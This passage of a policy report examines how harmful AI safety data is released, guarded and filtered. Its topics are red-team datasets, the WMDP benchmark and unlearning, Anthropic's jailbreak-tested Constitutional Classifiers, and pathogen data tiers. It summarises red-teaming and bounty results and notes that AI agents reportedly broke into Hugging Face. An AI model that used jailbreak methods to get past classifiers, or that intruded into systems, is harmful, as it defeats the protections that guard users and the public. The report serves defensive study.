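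Seeing a classifier's mistakes matters more for text than for photographs of obvious abuse, because people often disagree about whether text is harmful. BeaverTails' labellers agreed on whether an answer was safe about 82% of the time. Three people labelled each item in WildGuardMix's test set, and their agreement on whether an answer was harmful was 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When a classifier disagrees with such labels, a developer needs to read the text to tell which is wrong. Remote testing prevents this unless the dataset's holder agrees to show some examples, so it seems excessive for a list of insults but reasonable for private conversations or detailed weapons-related text.

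### The case for open release

Outsiders have found faults in these datasets that their makers missed or did not consider faults. Wang and colleagues criticised BeaverTails for marking answers as safe when a chatbot claimed to feel lonely or to have read a book, because such answers could lead to emotional manipulation. Do-Not-Answer treats this behaviour as a risk and includes 50 questions meant to provoke it. A developer who combined the two datasets without reading them could teach a classifier conflicting rules.

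Under another debatable rule in the instructions that Ji's team published, labellers were to ignore factual errors unless the errors concerned safety, law or morality. For example, an answer that describes the events of 6 January 2021 as an election in Ukraine counts as safe. The rule is sensible for a filter against dangerous advice but bad for one against political misinformation. Users can judge whether the labels suit their filter only because the instructions are public.

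Such scrutiny is impossible for most commercial tools. Rao and colleagues compared WildGuard with ten existing moderation tools and found that the makers of only two had released the training data. Wang and colleagues note that Meta collected many safety prompts for Llama 2 but did not release them. Another team withheld 317 harmful prompts it had used to test GPT-4 and Claude, so nobody else could repeat the test exactly.

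Another reason to publish such data is to save other researchers money. Few universities could spend what Anthropic spent, and without its data Ji's team would have had to pay people to invent thousands of harmful questions. Anthropic's release also had a precedent in Bot Adversarial Dialogues, an earlier, smaller collection that Ganguli and colleagues describe as widely used.

### The case against it

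Ganguli and colleagues published their reasons against releasing the data. People could train harmful chatbots on it, learn about weaknesses in products already in use, or be upset by reading it. Anthropic also worried that critics would pick out the nastiest examples and cause bad publicity. That last reason concerns the company's interests rather than the public's and should carry little weight in a decision about safety research.

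The most serious danger is that someone will train a model on the data. Even a small set of harmful examples can weaken a model's safety training, so releasing only a small sample of a dataset does not make it safe. A warning on the download page will not stop anyone who intends to misuse the data.

How much harm a release adds depends on what people could do without it. Alpaca-7B was a weak model even in 2023, and its advice on shoplifting in one published example is to plan carefully and avoid attention. Many of Do-Not-Answer's questions are even milder, since they ask for medical or legal advice or treat the chatbot as a friend. Keeping such material secret would hinder researchers more than criminals. Releasing a collection of accurate, detailed answers from a current model could do more harm, because it could give readers abilities they lacked.

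Waiting to publish can also reduce the risk. Publishing a jailbreak does less harm once developers have fixed the weakness it exploits, and Ganguli's team could have reduced one of its worries by waiting until nobody used the affected models. But delay doesn't make correct instructions for producing a dangerous substance any safer to publish, because they stay correct.

Open release also makes tests less trustworthy. A developer can train a chatbot on the public questions, deliberately or by accident when collecting text from the web, and the chatbot may then refuse those questions while still answering similar ones. Publishers can avoid this by keeping some questions secret and running the test themselves for anyone who asks. Outsiders could still examine the published part and judge whether its questions and labels are sensible.

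For ordinary abuse, the benefits of publishing requests and labels seem to outweigh the risks. The case for publishing is much weaker for answers that contain working instructions. Publishers rarely have to treat a whole dataset the same way. They could release the requests openly and restrict the worst answers.

### Privacy when the text comes from real users

WildGuardMix includes 1,888 prompts that real people typed to chatbots, taken from two public conversation datasets, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. An OpenAI moderation tool classified half of them as harmful. These people may have accepted terms that allowed research, but few would have expected a stranger to pick out their message as an example of harmful behaviour. Selecting harmful prompts also tends to pick out sensitive subjects. Someone who asks a chatbot about suicide or describes being abused may well be flagged, and has more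 to lose from exposure than someone who asks for a recipe.

Anthropic's workers were better informed. Anthropic told them that they were attacking a chatbot for research and that it might publish their conversations without names, and warned them not to include personal details. Some conversations nevertheless contained addresses, passport numbers or social security numbers, though the model had invented at least one of the addresses. Before release, Anthropic used software to find and remove text in these formats. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that some personal details may remain, and a search for number formats would not catch a person's name or an unusual life story.

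Anthropic also labelled each conversation with a number for the worker who wrote it. This helps researchers check whether a few prolific people are distorting the results. It also links each person's conversations, and the 50 or so most active workers wrote more than 600 each on average. Ganguli and colleagues state that readers cannot identify individuals from the dataset. That is probably true for most workers, but hundreds of conversations offer many more clues to a person's identity than one does.

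Deleting a conversation from WildChat at a user's request would not remove the prompt from WildGuardMix.

Rao and colleagues also used a method that exposes less of what users wrote. They used GPT-4 to extract jailbreak tactics, such as inventing a fictional setting, from real conversations. They then applied random combinations of these tactics to model-written requests. The resulting prompts reflect how people behave without repeating what any one person said, provided the descriptions of the tactics contain no personal details. Real users' prompts make up only about 2% of WildGuardMix's training set, which suggests that developers can often manage with few of them.

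### Leaks at contractors and hosts

Developers also share data with labelling companies, which can expose it. In 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI, a large data-labelling contractor, was managing work for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, the reporters reviewed 85 documents containing instructions, training data and project materials. Some were marked confidential, and strangers could edit some of them. It is not publicly known whether the exposed training data included harmful material for safety systems.

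The 2026 breach at Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, began after attackers tampered with LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI models. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that Mercor confirmed the breach, which may have exposed company and user data. Alger (2026), in *AI Startup Mercor, Which Works With Open AI and Anthropic*, puts the alleged theft at four terabytes, including source code, internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The hacking group Lapsus$ published samples, but teiss, a cybersecurity news site, cautioned that nobody had independently verified how much data the group had or whether all of it was authentic.

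Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a data breach, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The main concern was that competitors might learn how the companies train their models. By late April, contractors had filed at least seven class actions, and the exposed information included biometric data and screenshots of their computers, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026).

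Nobody appears to have publicly identified harmful training data among the files stolen from Mercor, but the screenshots show how such data could leak. If a contractor's employer records her screen while she labels threats or dangerous instructions, the recording becomes another copy of that text, probably stored with less protection than the dataset. A developer that sends harmful text to a contractor should therefore restrict or ban screen recording, set a date for deleting any copies, and ask which other companies' software will handle the files.

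A host's security can also fail. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face and reached a limited set of internal datasets, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that they also reached five customer datasets that appeared related to benchmarks. It is not publicly known whether any of these datasets held harmful text. A gate checks people who ask for a file, but it doesn't stop an intruder who reaches the host's storage another way. Publishers can encrypt the most dangerous files before uploading them and send the key separately to approved users, or keep those files off shared platforms.

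## Weapons-related data in the WMDP benchmark and in Anthropic's classifiers

Weapons-related writing is mostly legal to own, but it becomes more dangerous when somebody selects it, explains it and gives it to people who could not have found or understood it alone. The WMDP benchmark, which tests what models know, consists of published questions that come close to dangerous knowledge without containing it. Anthropic trained its classifiers on dangerous text written by a language model.

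### Questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, is a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Li, Pan and colleagues released it with their paper *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) because AI companies kept their own tests of such knowledge private, leaving outside researchers without a common measure. The first version had 4,157 questions and cost more than $200,000 to make, or about $48 a question.

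The WMDP team began with threat models, which describe the stages of an attack and where a chatbot could help. Academics and consultants then wrote questions about knowledge relevant to those stages. A question might cover earlier research that dangerous work builds on, a neighbouring topic, or one component of something that is harmful only when complete. The team preferred knowledge useful mainly for attack because it wanted developers to use the benchmark to remove knowledge from models, and removing knowledge of laboratory safety procedures would hurt honest users.

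The WMDP team immediately dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive, even if other experts disagreed. In biology and chemistry, the areas of most concern, two more experts checked every question. The first reviewers used their own ideas of risk instead of a common standard, so another group might have excluded different questions.

Outside lawyers helped the team check the benchmark against American export controls. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover military items, and the Export Administration Regulations cover civilian items that also have military uses. Both can apply to technical information as well as objects, which matters for files posted online because anyone abroad can download them. They can also apply when a company shows controlled information to a foreign employee inside the United States, so they matter even to a laboratory that publishes nothing.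 A dataset that passes this check may still be unsafe, because both sets of rules exempt much information that is already public, and public information can become more dangerous when somebody organises it.

### The restricted biology papers

Researchers also need ordinary text about a subject to remove a model's knowledge of it. Li's team collected the biology papers behind its questions and passages about computer attacks from the code-sharing site GitHub. An early copy of the project's instructions on the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms offers most of the text for download but directs readers to a separate form for the biology papers. The form belongs to SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that worked on the benchmark. Applicants must name their institutions and everyone who may have access, and agree not to share the papers with anyone else without permission.

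The papers came from PubMed, a public index of medical research, so the form mainly restricted access to the selection of papers. Choosing relevant papers from millions takes expertise, and anyone who has the finished collection can skip that work.

A later copy of the instructions, Ecosyste.ms' *The WMDP Benchmark*, lists the biology papers as being on Hugging Face with the other files. The Center for AI Safety's *WMDP Benchmark* page on Hugging Face does not indicate whether users need approval. A publisher that moves a restricted collection should state whether the old conditions still apply, particularly to people who received the collection under those conditions.

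### Whether a safe stand-in measures the danger

Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish and used them to check the public ones. Two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, scored about as well on the withheld questions as on the public set. After the team applied unlearning, which alters a trained model to remove particular knowledge, scores fell on both sets. Zephyr-7B's score on the public biology questions dropped from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

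This check made good use of questions that nobody could publish, and it is reasonable evidence that the biology stand-ins work. But with 122 questions, sampling error alone is about eight percentage points in either direction. The withheld questions also came from the same project and had the same format, which makes similar scores more likely. The team reported no such check for chemistry or computer security.

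Both sets test recall, but building a weapon also takes planning, materials and practical skill. Li and colleagues therefore consider a low score more informative than a high one. A model that scores low probably lacks knowledge it would need to help an attacker, but one that scores high may still be unable to combine the facts into a workable plan. GPT-4 already answered 82% of the biology questions correctly in 2024, which leaves little room to tell stronger models apart.

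The unlearning results also show how close the stand-ins are to useful science. After unlearning, Zephyr-7B's score on a broad knowledge test fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but its virology score fell from 52.4% to 22.9%. Li and colleagues suggest giving approved researchers access to the original model so that defenders can still use the knowledge that unlearning removes.

In April 2024, after the benchmark was published and people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI had given advice, the team removed some computer-security questions for being too long and some biology questions for having too little potential for misuse. The biology questions had passed a review meant to exclude dangerous questions. The version that Li and colleagues published at a conference that year has 3,668 questions. Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, a page in the British government's library of AI tests, still offers the benchmark.

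### Turning a written list into training examples

A benchmark can use stand-ins, but a classifier that guards a chatbot has to recognise the dangerous answers themselves. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic produced examples without collecting them from people. They started with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden subjects. Explaining school chemistry, for instance, is permitted, while helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is forbidden. The process then had five main steps:

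1. A model without safety training wrote requests covering every subject on the list.
2. The same model wrote harmful and harmless answers to them.
3. Another model removed any accidental refusals.
4. Software produced variations by translating and rewording the examples and by adding known methods of attack. A model also invented new attacks.
5. Anthropic added ordinary harmless text and trained one classifier to check requests and another to check answers as the chatbot writes them.

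The permitted subjects help keep the classifier from blocking every mention of chemistry. The list also makes updating easier, because staff can add a line and generate new examples if a new danger appears.

### What the classifiers blocked and what they cost

Anthropic first tested a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found a single method of getting answers to ten forbidden questions. An estimated 183 people actively took part, spending about 4,720 hours. None of their 113 reports described a method that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it far too strict for real use.

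A later version covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests it blocked more than 95% of attacks, while the same chatbot without classifiers blocked 14%. It refused about 19 more of 5,000 ordinary conversations (0.38%) and raised the cost of running the chatbot by 23.7%. Refusals rose more for chemistry questions. The improved method wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic when it covered the broader list of weapons. The human testers had attacked only the strict prototype, so their failure is weaker evidence about the versions that people could use.

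Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, cut the cost by checking in two stages. The first is a probe, which costs almost nothing because the chatbot has already computed the internal activity that it reads. The probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier that considers the request and the answer together. The team compared this system with its own version of the previous generation:

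| | Previous generation | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Relative computing cost of the safeguards | 100% | 3.5% |
| Serious weaknesses that testers found | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 1 in 198,000 attempts |
| Live requests refused | 0.073% | 0.050% |

The saving in computing costs is large and clear, but the other improvements are less certain. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up about four serious weaknesses on average, but would turn up one or none about one time in nine. Cunningham and colleagues also compare the new refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but the reduction is much smaller against their own figure of 0.073%. The refusal rate also includes requests that the system was right to refuse.

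Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the new system, and none found a way to make it answer all eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

### Who guards the machine-written collection

Anthropic's method spares labellers and leaves users' conversations out of the training data, but it creates a new harmful corpus. This corpus might be more useful to a thief than scientific papers, because it pairs questions with direct answers. Testing also produced about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, and marking schemes that list what a harmful answer would contain.

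Anthropic has published the method and example constitutions, and Sharma and colleagues say they left out some details to keep the system secure. They report that the harmless examples came from contractors rather than users. Neither paper's main text explains where Anthropic stores the hazardous examples, which employees can open them, whether it records access or when it deletes them. Anthropic may have strict rules on all of this, but readers of the research cannot judge them. A company could publish a retention period and state whether outsiders audit access without revealing anything useful to a thief.

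Developers have a reason to keep such collections large, because Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers improved with more training data and more kinds of variation. But Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on only about a quarter of the available data and found that adding more did not help. A developer could run the same comparison for each new classifier and keep only as much data as it needs.

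Unlike real abuse images, synthetic text can be replaced, so Anthropic could keep the constitution, delete the examples after training and generate new ones when it needs them. Engineers could then no longer trace a classifier's mistake to a particular example, so they might keep a small sample under tight control. But deletion would achieve little if someone could steal the model that wrote the examples and produce more, so that model needs at least as much protection as the text.

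It is also unclear how accurate the harmful examples have to be. A classifier might learn to recognise dangerous instructions from examples containing deliberate errors. If a trial showed that these worked as well as accurate ones, developers could train on text that would be much less useful to a thief.

### Filtering dangerous knowledge before training

A model that never learned dangerous facts would depend less on classifiers. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The filter first searched for suspicious terms, which takes little compute, and a classifier could then examine the flagged documents.

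The filtered models scored much lower than the others on WMDP's biology questions and performed as well on unrelated subjects. The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge of biological threats by training the models further on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about them. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models protected by earlier methods applied after training. Li and colleagues acknowledge that unlearning does not protect a model whose weights anyone can download, so filtering is particularly valuable for open models.

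Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that reaches it later, for instance through a search tool, so developers still need other safeguards. Sharma and colleagues also object that filtering is inflexible. If a developer discovers a new danger after training, it can retrain a classifier fairly quickly but would have to train the whole model again to filter its data. And because O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with WMDP, their results depend on how well its stand-in questions measure dangerous knowledge.

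Filtering also produces collections of dangerous text. Developers need examples of such text to build a filter, and the filter then separates the most relevant documents from the rest. A filter that removed one document in 100 from a set of 500 million would pick out five million. Many of these would be harmless, but together they would give an attacker a far better starting point than the original data.

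Testing the filtered models added to the problem because it used 300 million tokens, or more than 200 million words, of text on biological threats. The appendix to *Deep Ignorance* also includes instructions for a language model to turn a dense scientific document into a lecture or an exam while keeping the technical detail. Applying such instructions to hazardous papers produces extra versions that are easier to learn from.

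Developers can avoid keeping most of the documents their filters flag. Software can count these documents and delete them at once, except for a small random sample that staff can check for harmless text. As with LAION's links, developers should not publish the data both before and after filtering, because comparing the two versions would reveal what was removed.

### Controlling pathogen data by tiers

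Some AI models learn from genetic sequences and laboratory measurements instead of prose. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) describe two such models, ESM3 and Evo 2, whose developers left out data on certain viruses. Both models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. But Evo 2 improved when some of the same researchers trained it further on the kind of data its developers had left out. A developer's filter therefore gives limited protection if others can obtain the data.

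Bloomfield and colleagues would control the data before it reaches developers. They propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, or BDLs, with stricter controls for data more likely to give a model dangerous abilities:

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not covered below, which is the vast majority of biological data | None required |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, usage records and download limits |
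| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread between species or escape detection | Verified identity, hardware keys and hidden marks for tracing leaks |
| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that infect humans more or less harmful or contagious | Approval for each use, inside a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | Which changes make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous | Advance screening of users and the closest monitoring |

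Health researchers already work with patient records in secure environments, where outsiders' code runs on the data holder's computers. Training a large AI model in such an environment is harder because it requires far more computing power and the finished model might reveal its training data. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore prohibit removing a model's weights from the environment if the model was trained on the most hazardous data.

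The rules would apply only to new data. Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write clear definitions. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, committees would review their decisions by a fixed deadline, and an independent body would hear appeals. Private companies would have to follow the same rules as government-funded laboratories, which many earlier American policies on risky research did not require.

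More than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). Bloomfield and colleagues make a narrower claim, that participants in a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering supported data controls. These supporters may not all accept the framework's five levels.

Other proposals would add controls at later stages. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, sets out tiers for users of the tools themselves. In *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues treat data governance as one part of prevention, alongside oversight of AI models and screening of synthetic DNA orders.

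### Objections from open science

Supporters of the tiers agree that open data has served science well. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a related article in *Science*, proposes keeping data open in almost all fields and having governments regularly reassess the restrictions. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, a podcast page about the proposal, puts the restricted share at about 1% of biological data. That share is a poor measure of how much the restrictions would hinder science, because the restricted data would include much of what researchers need to design vaccines and anticipate new variants.

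The most serious practical worry is delay. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), an essay by a University of Virginia researcher who otherwise praises the proposal, asks how the tiers would have worked early in the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant, continuing outbreak. But scientists need data most urgently before officials know how significant an outbreak is. It would be safer to automatically exempt data about any newly discovered human outbreak and require the Board to justify any restriction.

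Slow committees could also hold up ordinary research. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the committees controlling access to human genetic data at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, can take months to decide, and that some decisions have seemed arbitrary. Fixed deadlines and appeals would help only if the committees had enough staff. Secure environments are expensive, so without public funding the rules would favour large laboratories over small ones.

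The scientific basis for the levels is also unsettled. The higher levels mainly cover measurements of what viruses do, on the assumption that a model cannot infer this from genetic sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that some models already use only sequences to predict how well viruses will grow or spread. If these models keep improving, the rules would restrict useful measurements while leaving the more important data at a lower level. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative supports tiered access but considers it an open question whether controls on human pathogens alone would be enough. Researchers could reduce this uncertainty by training models with and without each type of data and comparing their abilities, but they would need the proposed secure environments, which do not yet have funding.

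Even well-chosen tiers would fail if other countries published the same data openly. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their system can last only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules. Until then, American restrictions could slow American scientists and give limited protection, though they would still keep those scientists' data from spreading freely.
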